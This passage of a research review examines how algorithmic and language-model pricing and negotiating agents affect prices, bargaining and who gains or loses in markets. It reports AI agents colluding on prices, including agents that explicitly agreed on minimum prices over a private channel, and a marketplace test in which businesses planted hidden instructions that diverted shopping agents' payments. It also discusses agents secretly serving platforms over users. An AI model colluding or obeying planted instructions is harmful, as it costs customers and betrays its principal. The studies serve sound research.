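Sellers that don't care about each other can also keep prices high if they compete repeatedly. In the example of identical bikes at $100, a shop that cuts its price to $99 gains $290 in the first week. If the other shop responds by selling at cost for just one week, the first shop loses the $300 it would otherwise have earned, so the cut doesn't pay. The threat of this response is an even stronger deterrent if the rival reacts within an hour, because the cut then wins very few extra customers.

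Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms would discover this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge after each combination of recent prices. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

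new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (this round's profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next round).

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random.

Two such programs, competing in a market for similar but not identical products, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though usually somewhat less than the monopoly price. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other responded with a period of low prices, after which both gradually returned to the old level. With three or four sellers the effect was weaker, but prices remained well above the competitive level.

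The punishment matters because high prices alone could be a mistake. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that programs with no memory and no concern for the future also restricted their output, which raised prices, even though they couldn't punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues think those programs had probably failed to learn. They call high prices "collusion" only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes them profitable. A firm would soon replace software that overcharged by mistake, but it would have no reason to replace software that colluded successfully.

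Later work has cast doubt on how often this would happen in practice. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than eleven years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier but treat the time scale as an open issue. Competitors can also exploit a program that is still learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites both problems as barriers to adoption. It also cites research by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which just telling such programs that higher prices reduce sales could change the outcome substantially.

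Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) add in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the high prices depend on the programs' settings, the structure of the market and whether the sellers use the same algorithm. They ran seven other learning algorithms against each other and themselves for ten million rounds, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices. Two of the three exceptions involved an algorithm called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played itself. The tests used identical products, which make undercutting more profitable, and did not include Q-learning, so they do not contradict Calvano and colleagues. But they do suggest that a program can learn from its profits for a very long time without learning to collude.

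### German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behavior, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes fell within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

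Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for support from the brand's headquarters. A brand's decision to subsidize the software affects whether a station adopts it, but should have little to do with conditions near that station.

Two of the researchers summarize the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between what it charges and what its fuel costs, by about 15%. The effect appeared only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The pump price rose by a much smaller percentage,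 because most of it covers fuel and tax.

If the software had simply forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. The pattern therefore suggests that it changed how rivals responded to each other. Clark and Ershov report that where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

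Assad and colleagues could not observe what the software was designed to do, or whether competing stations had bought it from the same supplier, whose system might then have coordinated them directly. Clark and Ershov also say that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the firms involved. The finding still matters to a firm choosing a pricing agent, because a station that adopted the software without its rivals gained nothing measurable from it.

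### When one seller is faster

In Germany, margins rose when rivals had similar technology. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) instead examined sellers with different technology. It provides the closest evidence from a real market on what happens when different kinds of agents interact.

They collected hourly prices for over-the-counter allergy drugs from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fast retailers reacted quickly when a slower one changed its price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more.

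The two-shop example with similar bikes shows why speed might have this effect. Suppose one shop sets its price every Sunday and the other can respond within the hour. The slow shop gains little from a low price, because the fast shop will cut its own price in response. The slow shop also loses less by charging more, because the fast shop will raise its price too. The slow shop therefore does best by charging $64, and the fast shop's best response is $62. Both prices are above the competitive $61. The slow shop earns $1,344 a week and the fast one $1,452, compared with $1,323 each if they set prices at the same time.

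To a customer, the slow shop would look much like the shop with a nice agent, which charged about $65 while its hard rival charged $62. But the slow shop charges more because it cannot respond in time, and both shops know it. It has no concern for its rival and makes no threats. Brown and MacKay stress that prices can rise this way without collusion. If all sellers use software that automatically follows rivals' prices, even simple formulas can support the monopoly price. This is another possible explanation for the German results.

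Using a simulation model fitted to the drug market, Brown and MacKay estimated that these differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. The fastest retailers gained most. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right. The 30% price gap may partly reflect other differences between the retailers, such as customer loyalty.

In the model, each firm does better when its software runs at a different speed from its rival's than when both run at the same speed, so slow retailers may not buy faster software and the gap can persist. A firm with the softer agent may earn less than its competitor and still have no reason to change.

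Automatic pricing rules can also combine badly. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. Each rule made some sense on its own, but neither seller can have wanted the result.

### Language models avoid price wars

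Language models remove one of the main doubts about Q-learning, because they can set sensible prices without long trial and error. Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set 300 prices. Before each one, it read up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximize its user's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a machine.

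The agents reached prices above the competitive level within those 300 rounds. How high prices went depended on wording that most users would consider harmless. One version of the prompt told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and another told it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The first version led to higher prices and brought total profits close to the monopoly level. Agents with that prompt still said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on rather than what they knew.

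Fish and colleagues found part of the reason in the agents' notes. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences influenced prices, they rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then charged substantially more than it had originally. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

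GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2. High prices also persisted when the two firms used different kinds of agents.

Each agent worked only for its own user's profit and held back because it expected aggression to be costly, so these agents were not nice in the sense of caring about a rival's gain. Fish and colleagues consider it an open question what in a model's training causes this caution, so their results do not show that alignment tuning is responsible.

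Agents that can talk to each other can also agree on prices explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs each tried to maximize their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

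Anthropic connects this to a broader pattern in which copies of the same model tend to make the same choices in similar circumstances. If two shops use the same vendor's model, each agent may settle on the price the other would have chosen, without having to learn anything about its rival. But similar agents do not always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic also ran, the agents all adopted one strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

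### Competitive or not, with the same model

Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can produce very high or very low prices, depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Their main experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market like the one with two shops selling identical bikes, where the cheaper seller wins every customer.

Full-history agents read the full record of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, and posted one price each round. Summary agents saw only how well their own past prices had done on average, and every 25 rounds they chose how often to charge each of 21 possible prices.

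Scaled to the bike example, two full-history agents charged about $91 and customers kept 15% of the surplus, while two summary agents charged about $43 and customers kept 95%.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered, using a market with similar but not identical products. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The full-history agents scored 0.97. Replacing the full record with a summary lowered the score to 0.53. Hiding only the rival's price lowered it to 0.56, although results varied widely between runs. Making both changes lowered it to 0.31. Whether the agent named one price or a range of probabilities made little difference by itself.

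High prices also reduced the total surplus in that market, because some customers bought nothing. With full-history agents, the market lost 12.9% of the surplus that competition would have produced, compared with 0.8% for a version of the summary agent.

The agents' notes fit these results. Full-history agents often wrote about price wars and holding a high price. Summary agents could not see their rival, which makes cooperation difficult, and they wrote mostly about which of their own prices had sold.

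### Anchor and harvest

When Bichler and colleagues put different types of agents in the same market, one seller often held a high price while another charged slightly less and took most of the customers. They call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The high-priced seller, the anchor, sometimes lowered its price for a while to win customers back, then raised it again.

The table converts some of their results to the bike example. In the mixed markets, the summary agents updated their prices every round. Some chose among prices at random, and others posted a single price.

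| Sellers | Average price | Customers' share of the surplus | Largest share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history and random summary agent, both see rival's price | $99 | 2% | Summary agent, 66% |
| Same pair, summary agent cannot see rival's price | $77 | 39% | Summary agent, 71% |
| Full-history and single-price summary agent, both see rival's price | $81 | 31% | Summary agent, 86% |
| Same pair, summary agent cannot see rival's price | $76 | 41% | Full-history agent, 75% |
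| One full-history and two random summary agents, all see rivals' prices | $44 | 93% | Full-history agent, 89% |
| Four full-history agents | $100 | 0% | Equal, 25% each |

In the first market, the full-history agent charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 rounds. The summary agent matched that price in two-thirds of those rounds. In the remaining third, it charged one step less and won every customer, so it earned nearly twice as much as its rival.

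The anchor's owner earned less than its rival but still received 34% of the profit, or about a third of the entire surplus. In a market of two summary agents, each seller would have received 2% or 3%. Compared with real competition, both sellers gained at customers' expense.

The anchor does not always earn so much. When Bichler and colleagues repeated the third pairing with a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and let it reason before answering, the full-history agent took 96% of the profit. The other seller's 4% was less than 4% of the surplus, hardly more than it could have expected from competition. The agents had also switched roles, since the summary agent had profited with Gemini. Each mixed market was run only once, for 300 rounds, so these results show what can happen but not which type of agent usually wins.

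The last two rows of the table also show that more sellers do not always mean lower prices. Three sellers of mixed types undercut each other almost to cost, while four of the same type held the monopoly price. The price customers pay may thus depend more on whether one seller undercuts the others than on how many sellers there are.

Against four older, standard learning algorithms, the version of the summary agent that updated every 25 rounds took 71% to 72% of the profit, mainly by charging less while those algorithms were still learning. Customers kept 72% to 84% of the surplus. A full-history agent did much worse against an older algorithm called coin betting, which priced just below it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the full-history agent gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about $61 on the bike scale. A hard agent can therefore exploit a cooperative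 one until the cooperative agent stops cooperating, and customers then gain from the lower prices.

### Training an agent to be selfish or moral

None of these experiments changed an agent's preferences directly, but Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained one version of GPT-4o to maximize its own payoff and another to balance that payoff against a moral test inspired by Kant, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They worked out the best choices under each set of preferences in simple games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and trained the models on those choices and the reasoning behind them.

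They then had the agents set prices in a two-seller market, using one prompt that implicitly encouraged high prices and another that emphasized competition.

| Agent | Prompt that encourages high prices | Prompt that emphasizes competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Selfish version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
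| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The original model, which Lu and colleagues found too cooperative in the simple games, charged customers the highest prices under both prompts. A general tendency to cooperate could explain this if it extended to rival sellers. But the model's prices also changed the most between the two prompts, so it may have been more inclined to follow the prompts' wording.

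The comparison between the two trained versions is cleaner, because both received the same kind of training and differed in the preferences they learned. The moral version charged less under both prompts, which is surprising because the Kantian test seems to favor higher prices. If each shop in the example picks the price that would work best if both shops charged it, and counts only the shops' profits, it will choose the monopoly price of $82. The moral version may have learned to give weight to customers' interests, or it may have learned to give less weight to profit. Its training games had no customers or other outsiders, so the training did not settle how it should treat them.

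Low prices also cost the agent's owner money. In the example with similar bikes, a shop that charges $58 instead of the competitive $61 loses $63 a week once its rival has adjusted, and the rival loses $123. Lu and colleagues describe choosing an agent's preferences as a strategic decision for the firm, and a firm that cared only about its own profit would not choose the moral version in a competitive market.

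### What carries over to bargaining

The threat of punishment carries over only where the same parties meet again. Two agents that negotiate a supply contract every month could learn that a harsh demand now will bring a harsher reply later, and both might moderate their demands. In a one-off sale of a used bike, neither agent can punish the other later, but a model that has learned a general habit of avoiding conflict may hold back anyway. That habit raises the owner's profit when the agent is pricing against rival sellers, but in a single negotiation it could lead the agent to accept a worse price.

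Knowing more about the other side probably softens bargaining agents as well as pricing agents. Bichler and colleagues' pricing agents competed less when they could see their rival's prices. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations, most agents that knew the other side's reservation price conceded more than agents that did not. A firm should therefore test the whole system it plans to use, including what the agent can see, not only the model and the prompt.

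The case for cooperation between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent doesn't apply to rival sellers' agents, or the reverse. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that show some concern for each other may save a sale that benefits both principals, but rival sellers have no trade with each other to save. A vendor that trains its agents to cooperate with other agents in general would encourage both kinds of cooperation, so it would need to teach them to tell a trading partner from a competitor.

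The two settings also overlap, because a buyer can often negotiate with several sellers. If two people are selling similar used bikes and each would accept $40, competition between their agents can keep the price close to $40 even for a buyer whose own agent is soft. But if both sellers' agents hold out for $90, even a hard agent will struggle to get her a better price. How the sellers' agents treat each other may therefore matter more to the buyer than how well her own agent bargains.

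In these pricing experiments, formulas determined whether customers bought at the posted price, and the customers had no agents of their own. In Bichler and colleagues' market with three full-history agents, the lowest price ranged from about $42 to $98 on the bike scale as the sellers repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again. A buyer's agent that could wait a few rounds might have saved its principal more than $50.

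## Who in the market gains and who loses?

When a seller's agent gets $80 for the bike instead of $70, the extra $10 is a *transfer* from the buyer. If the agent holds out so long that the buyer gives up, the whole $60 surplus is a *loss*, because nobody receives it. The outcome also affects people outside the negotiation, including other buyers, people who have no agent, and the vendors.

### Telling a transfer from a loss

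Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, and their agents always settle at $70. The seller then switches to a harder agent that gets $80 but fails to reach a deal one time in ten. The seller's average gain rises from $30 to $36, and the buyer's falls from $30 to $18. Of the $12 the buyer loses, $6 goes to the seller and $6 is lost to both because some sales fail. If the new agent fails one time in four, the seller's average gain is $30, the same as before the switch, and the buyer's is $15, half of what it was.

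A nice agent may be the buyer's best response to a hard seller's agent. One that always accepts $80 leaves her $20 better off, which is $2 more than she averages when a tenth of the sales fail. Delay also causes a loss, because a buyer who gets the bike in August instead of May loses three months of riding that the seller does not gain.

Third-party buyers can lose even when both principals in a negotiation do well. The clearest case is when rival sellers' agents keep prices high, because the extra profit comes from customers. A badly negotiated supply contract may also hurt shoppers. In Liang and Xu's supply game, the payment between the manufacturer and the shop doesn't affect shoppers, but if they agree on too small a quantity, some shoppers go without the product.

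### An upgrade that both sides buy

Suppose vendors sell an upgrade that costs $6 per deal and shifts $10 per deal from the counterpart to whoever uses it. If only the buyer of the bike upgrades, she gains $4 after paying for the upgrade and the seller loses $10. The seller then has a reason to upgrade too, because he can recover $10 by spending $6. Once both have upgraded, the price is back at $70 and each is $6 worse off than at the start.

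| Who upgrades | Buyer | Seller | Vendors' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the buyer | +$4 | −$10 | +$6 |
| Both | −$6 | −$6 | +$12 |

Each row adds up to zero, so the upgrade creates no value and the principals' money goes to the vendors. Some of that money may be a loss to the economy, depending on how much the vendors spend to provide the upgrades. If each upgrade uses $5 worth of chips and electricity, the vendors keep only $2 of their $12.

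Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game of this kind, in which every stakeholder designs an agent for its own benefit and the result can be bad for all. In the example, neither principal can do better by declining the upgrade, because doing so saves $6 but gives up $10, whatever the other side does.

Suppose each upgrade also adds *g* dollars to the surplus, perhaps because the upgraded agent finds terms that suit both sides better, and the two sides share this equally. If both upgrade, each gains *g* − 6, so both are better off whenever an upgrade creates more than the $6 it costs. Each ends up $2 ahead if *g* = 8 and $2 behind if *g* = 4. Even when *g* = 4, each side still has a reason to upgrade, and the vendors still collect $12.

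Upgrades could create value, since the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests missed at least a third of the possible surplus when several terms were open. But when price is the only term and nearly every negotiation succeeds, *g* is probably close to zero.

Project Deal offers a rough check on whether the gains cancel out when both sides upgrade. Opus gained sellers $2.68 and saved buyers $2.45 compared with Haiku. If these effects simply offset each other, the price changes by only 23 cents when both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus. Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, although the items in the two groups may have differed. Opus users completed more deals, but it is unclear whether these were new trades or ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made, so the experiment doesn't show how much value the better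 model created.

How much the vendors gain depends on what they can charge. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that human negotiators can charge a lot in adversarial deals because the best ones are scarce, whereas a vendor can copy software at almost no cost. Competition between vendors might push the $6 down to a few cents, which would make the arms race nearly harmless to the principals. But if agents bargain better with more computing power, prices could rise with the stakes. Two firms negotiating a $10 million contract might each spend heavily on computation just to keep up with the other, and that money would be a real loss.

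### Deals that agents make possible

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to help mainly by lowering *transaction costs*, the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Their chapter's title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs determine much of how firms and markets are organized.

In the bike sale, suppose haggling would take each person time worth $35. The combined cost of $70 would exceed the $60 surplus, so they wouldn't bother. If agents can haggle for $1 each, the sale goes ahead and creates $58 of value. Even a buyer whose soft agent pays $85 is $14 better off than with no bike, though she would do better still with a harder agent.

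Agents also have little reason to hurry. Shahidi and colleagues imagine them negotiating with many landlords at once, and starting in January 2026 on summer 2027 rentals. This should make bargaining take less effort, but it may not reduce the damage from standoffs. In Abreu and Gul's model, if each day of waiting hurts both sides half as much, a standoff lasts twice as long, so it destroys the same share of the surplus.

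Shahidi and colleagues note that once AI makes a customized cover letter nearly free, applicants can flood employers with applications, which makes screening more expensive and good candidates harder to find. The market as a whole may work worse even though each applicant acts sensibly. A landlord who reads and answers inquiries himself would face the same problem.

People with no agent may also get worse terms. A person haggling with software spends an evening on something that takes the other side almost no effort, and bargaining theory predicts that the side that loses more from delay gets less. However, other people's agents can help those who have none. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which groups of people negotiated with access to an AI advisor, coach or delegate, about half of the gains from delegating went to people who had not used the agent.

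Who gains also depends on how shops set prices. If a shop posts one price for everybody, customers whose agents compare every shop in town push that price down for people who shop by themselves too. If the shop quotes each customer a separate price, it can give the discount only to those with agents. Shahidi and colleagues think personalized prices are more likely once agents reveal detailed preferences, but they leave open who would benefit. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and that this mostly didn't happen.

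### Does a fast seller beat a good one?

Agents can improve a market only if they choose well among the offers they find. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and features, and paid for one of the offers they received. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

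When each customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible for customers. Customers gained less when agents had to search for themselves, and less still when searches returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

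Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor only 4.5 times as often as the third. They warn that businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving their products.

That conclusion may go too far. In a companion test of whether agents favored the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the speed test also used identical businesses, taking the first offer did the customer no harm, and the test shows only that agents favor the fastest business when offers are equally good. The longer lists are better evidence that haste harms customers, because those businesses differed and customers ended up with worse choices. The researchers suspect that agents received poor offers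 early and took them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may compare more offers before choosing.

If the habit persists, it creates another arms race, this time between sellers. A restaurant that pays for faster computer servers takes customers from a slower rival, but once both have paid, neither has an advantage. Diners save a few seconds, which they probably value less than a better meal.

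Some businesses in the experiment also cheated by putting fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions into their descriptions. One description told customers' agents not to contact competitors because of a supposed *E. coli* outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. The cheating hurt customers with weaker agents, as well as honest businesses that lost sales.

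### Differences between the people who write the prompts

Imas, Lee and Misra found in *Agentic Interactions* that results varied at least as much between AI agents as between people bargaining for themselves, even though a shy person and a confident one can use the same model.

According to a presentation by Imas, Lee and Misra, participants wrote one prompt for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. They could run as many practice negotiations as they wanted. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 of surplus their agents won on average. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

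The results still varied widely. Some of this was chance, because a language model given the same prompt twice may bargain differently. But according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, 73% of the variation depended on who wrote the prompts. Measured traits such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience accounted for about 17%, and a numerical summary of the prompts' wording accounted for 63%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

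The agents knew nothing about the traits of the people who instructed them, so any influence of those traits must have come through the instructions. Men and women got different results when they bargained in person, and the gap reversed when their agents bargained for them. Someone who bargains badly at a car dealership may therefore be good at instructing an agent, and vice versa.

Imas and colleagues call this skill *machine fluency*, the ability to get an AI agent to pursue what its user actually wants, and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's data on how people use AI and places the main divide between experienced users and newcomers.

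In the Camry experiment, better models made little difference, which seems to conflict with Project Deal. One possible reason is that the Camry participants wrote a whole strategy and practiced with it, while Anthropic's employees gave a short interview and left more of the strategy to their agents. Another is that giving both sides a better model would leave the average price about the same, as in the arms-race example. Bronevetsky's notes also suggest that people's prompts will matter less as vendors train agents specifically to negotiate. Users would then depend more on the vendor's choices.

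### Who gets the better agent?

Cheap agents could give ordinary people representation that only the wealthy have been able to afford. A family buying a house, for example, does so perhaps once a decade and bargains with people who sell houses every week. Shahidi and colleagues argue that an agent drawing on millions of past transactions would give every user the bargaining power of someone who trades all the time.

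According to Colliander, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT prompt competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models can bring negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. She also said that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) also see both possibilities in *Agentic Inequality*, and distinguish between having an agent at all and having a good one.

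Which effect dominates probably depends on how people negotiated before they had agents. Suppose two tenants are negotiating their rents, and each has $60 a month to split with the landlord. Without help, each tenant would get $20. With a free agent the poorer tenant gets $25, and with a premium agent the richer one gets $35. If neither had help before, the gap between them has grown from nothing to $10. But if the richer tenant already paid a lawyer who got him $40, the gap has shrunk from $20 to $10. In both cases the poorer tenant gains $5 a month at the landlord's expense. Agents are therefore more likely to reduce inequality in housing and executive pay, where the wealthy already hire negotiators, than in everyday purchases, where hardly anyone does.

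Landlords can buy agents as well, and the more often an organization negotiates, the more reason it has to pay for a good one. If extra computation costs $50 and improves a price by 1%, it pays for itself on a $500,000 house but not on a $100 bike. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computation to level off eventually. If it does, vendors might offer free agents funded by advertising, or a limited free version alongside a paid one, and the free version might be nearly as good.

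Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* applies Zhu and colleagues' findings to small suppliers with few resources, which could lose profit on every sale because they bargain with a weaker model. A large retailer bargaining with thousands of such suppliers would gain a little from each.

Equal access to the same agent would not guarantee equal benefits, because some goals are easier to explain to an agent than others. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, noise and many other things. Because sellers need less time to explain what they want, they may benefit from agents sooner than buyers do.

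### Losses that nobody notices

Markets usually punish a bad product because customers complain, warn others or switch to a competitor, but customers have to notice the problem first. In Project Deal, participants rated the weaker model's deals as just as fair as the stronger model's.

A principal rarely learns what other deals she could have got. A buyer who pays $80 for a bike worth $100 to her sees a gain of $20. She doesn't know that the seller would have taken $40, or that another agent would have paid $70. If the negotiation fails, she can't tell whether her agent bargained too hard or the seller wanted too much.

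A firm that makes thousands of purchases can find out whether its agent is losing it money by using two agents on similar contracts and comparing the prices, but someone who sells one bike every few years cannot. Hidden losses are therefore likely to last longest among individuals and small suppliers, and a vendor could keep these customers for years with an agent that costs them money on every deal. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for benchmarks and recommendations, though vendors may tune their agents to score well on the tests. Even good information may not lead people to choose the best agent, because in *Choose Your Agent* people did not reliably adopt the kind of assistance that gained them the most.

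Some of the hidden losses may be deliberate. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent also serves without the user being able to tell. A shopping site that gives customers a free agent could have it favor the products that earn the site the most. The agent might be polite, honest about prices and quick to close a deal, and its user might still pay $10 more than they would have elsewhere.

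People's inability to tell how well their agents bargain should also slow the race among individuals to buy better ones, because someone who can't tell whether a $6 upgrade shifted the price by $10 has less reason to buy it. But people may pay for an agent without knowing how well it bargains. After Project Deal, 46% of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for a service like it, though none of them yet knew which model had represented them in which market.

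## Does competition push vendors toward harder agents?

In one-off haggling, competition probably favors harder agents, because a principal gains by using one against counterparts whose agents are nice. How far this goes depends mostly on whether two hard agents can reach a deal with each other. If they usually can, every principal has a reason to choose a hard agent, but if they usually fail to agree, some principals are better off with a nice one.

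### When hard agents meet each other

Suppose many principals meet in random pairs, and each pair has $60 to divide. Two nice agents get $30 each. A hard agent gets $45 against a nice one, which gets $15. Two hard agents also split the money evenly when they agree, but some of their negotiations fail. Each averages $9 if they close 30% of their deals and $18 if they close 60%.

| | Against a nice agent | Against a hard agent |
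|---|---|---|
| Nice agent's gain | $30 | $15 |
| Hard agent's gain | $45 | $9 or $18 |

If two hard agents close a deal in 30% of their meetings, the first principal to switch to a hard agent raises her gain from $30 to $45. As others follow, hard agents meet each other more often and do worse. If *h* is the share of agents that are hard, a nice agent averages 30(1 − *h*) + 15*h* and a hard one averages 45(1 − *h*) + 9*h*. The two are equal, at about $19, when *h* is about 71%. Above that share nice agents do better, so some principals switch back. At 71%, about half of all meetings are between two hard agents and 70% of those fail, so the market loses 36% of its surplus.

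With a closing rate of 60%, a hard agent does better than a nice one against both nice and hard opponents, so every principal chooses a hard agent and gains $18. They would all gain more if everyone used nice agents, but a principal who switched alone would get only $15.

Against a hard agent, a nice agent always gets $15, while another hard agent gets an average of $30 multiplied by the rate at which two hard agents close a deal. Once that rate exceeds 50%, no principal has a reason to keep using a nice agent.

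| Deals that two hard agents close | Agents that are hard | Average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $22.50 | 25% |
| 30% | 71% | $19.29 | 36% |
| 50% | 100% | $15.00 | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | $18.00 | 40% |
| 90% | 100% | $27.00 | 10% |
| 99% | 100% | $29.70 | 1% |

The loss is largest in the middle of the table, where hard agents agree with each other only some of the time. If they never agree, half of the principals avoid them, which limits the damage. If they nearly always agree, everybody uses one and little is lost. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiments closed every deal with each other, so in contracts like theirs, vendors could face strong pressure to make agents harder, but the damage could be small. Deals with less to gain would probably fail more often.

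A vendor that supplied every agent would have no reason to make them hard. In the 60% case, its customers would average $30 with nice agents and $18 with hard ones. Now suppose two vendors each have half the market, and only one makes its agents hard. That vendor's customers average $31.50 and the other's average $22.50, so customers who notice the gap will switch. These will mostly be firms with many contracts, so the pressure on vendors should come first from business customers.

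### Choosing an agent for its effect on the other side

A principal may also want a hard agent because of how the counterpart will respond to it. Economists call choosing an agent for this reason *strategic delegation*. The paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. Someone who gives an agent irreversible instructions is committed to them. If the buyer's agent cannot pay more than $50 for the bike and the seller knows it, he can take $50 or keep the bike. Selling gains him $10, so he sells, and the buyer gets the other $50 of the $60 surplus.

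John Vickers applied this idea to firms in 1985. He showed that an owner who wants only profit can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about output. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, then found that owners want tougher managers when firms compete by choosing quantities and softer ones when they compete by choosing prices.

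Suppose two workshops build identical bikes for $40 each, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of bikes they build together each week. If both managers maximize profit, each workshop builds 20 bikes and sells them at $60. Now one owner tells his manager to treat a bike as costing only $25. That workshop builds 30. The other manager expects this and cuts back to 15, because building more would push the price down further. The first owner's profit rises from $400 to $450, and the other's falls to $225.

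When firms compete on price, the same trick works in reverse. In the earlier example of two shops selling similar bikes, an owner can tell her manager to treat a $40 bike as if it cost about $45. The manager then charges more, and the rival shop does best by charging more too.

| | Neither owner does this | One owner does | Both owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing quantities: tougher manager | $400 each, price $60 | $450 and $225, price $55 | $288 each, price $52 |
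| Choosing prices: softer manager | $1,323 each, price $61 | $1,344 and $1,452, prices $64 and $62 | $1,482 each, price $65 |

Profits and prices fall when both owners adopt tougher managers and rise when both adopt softer ones. Sklivas describes delegation as moving the market closer to perfect competition in the first case and closer to collusion in the second. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when costs are uncertain, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

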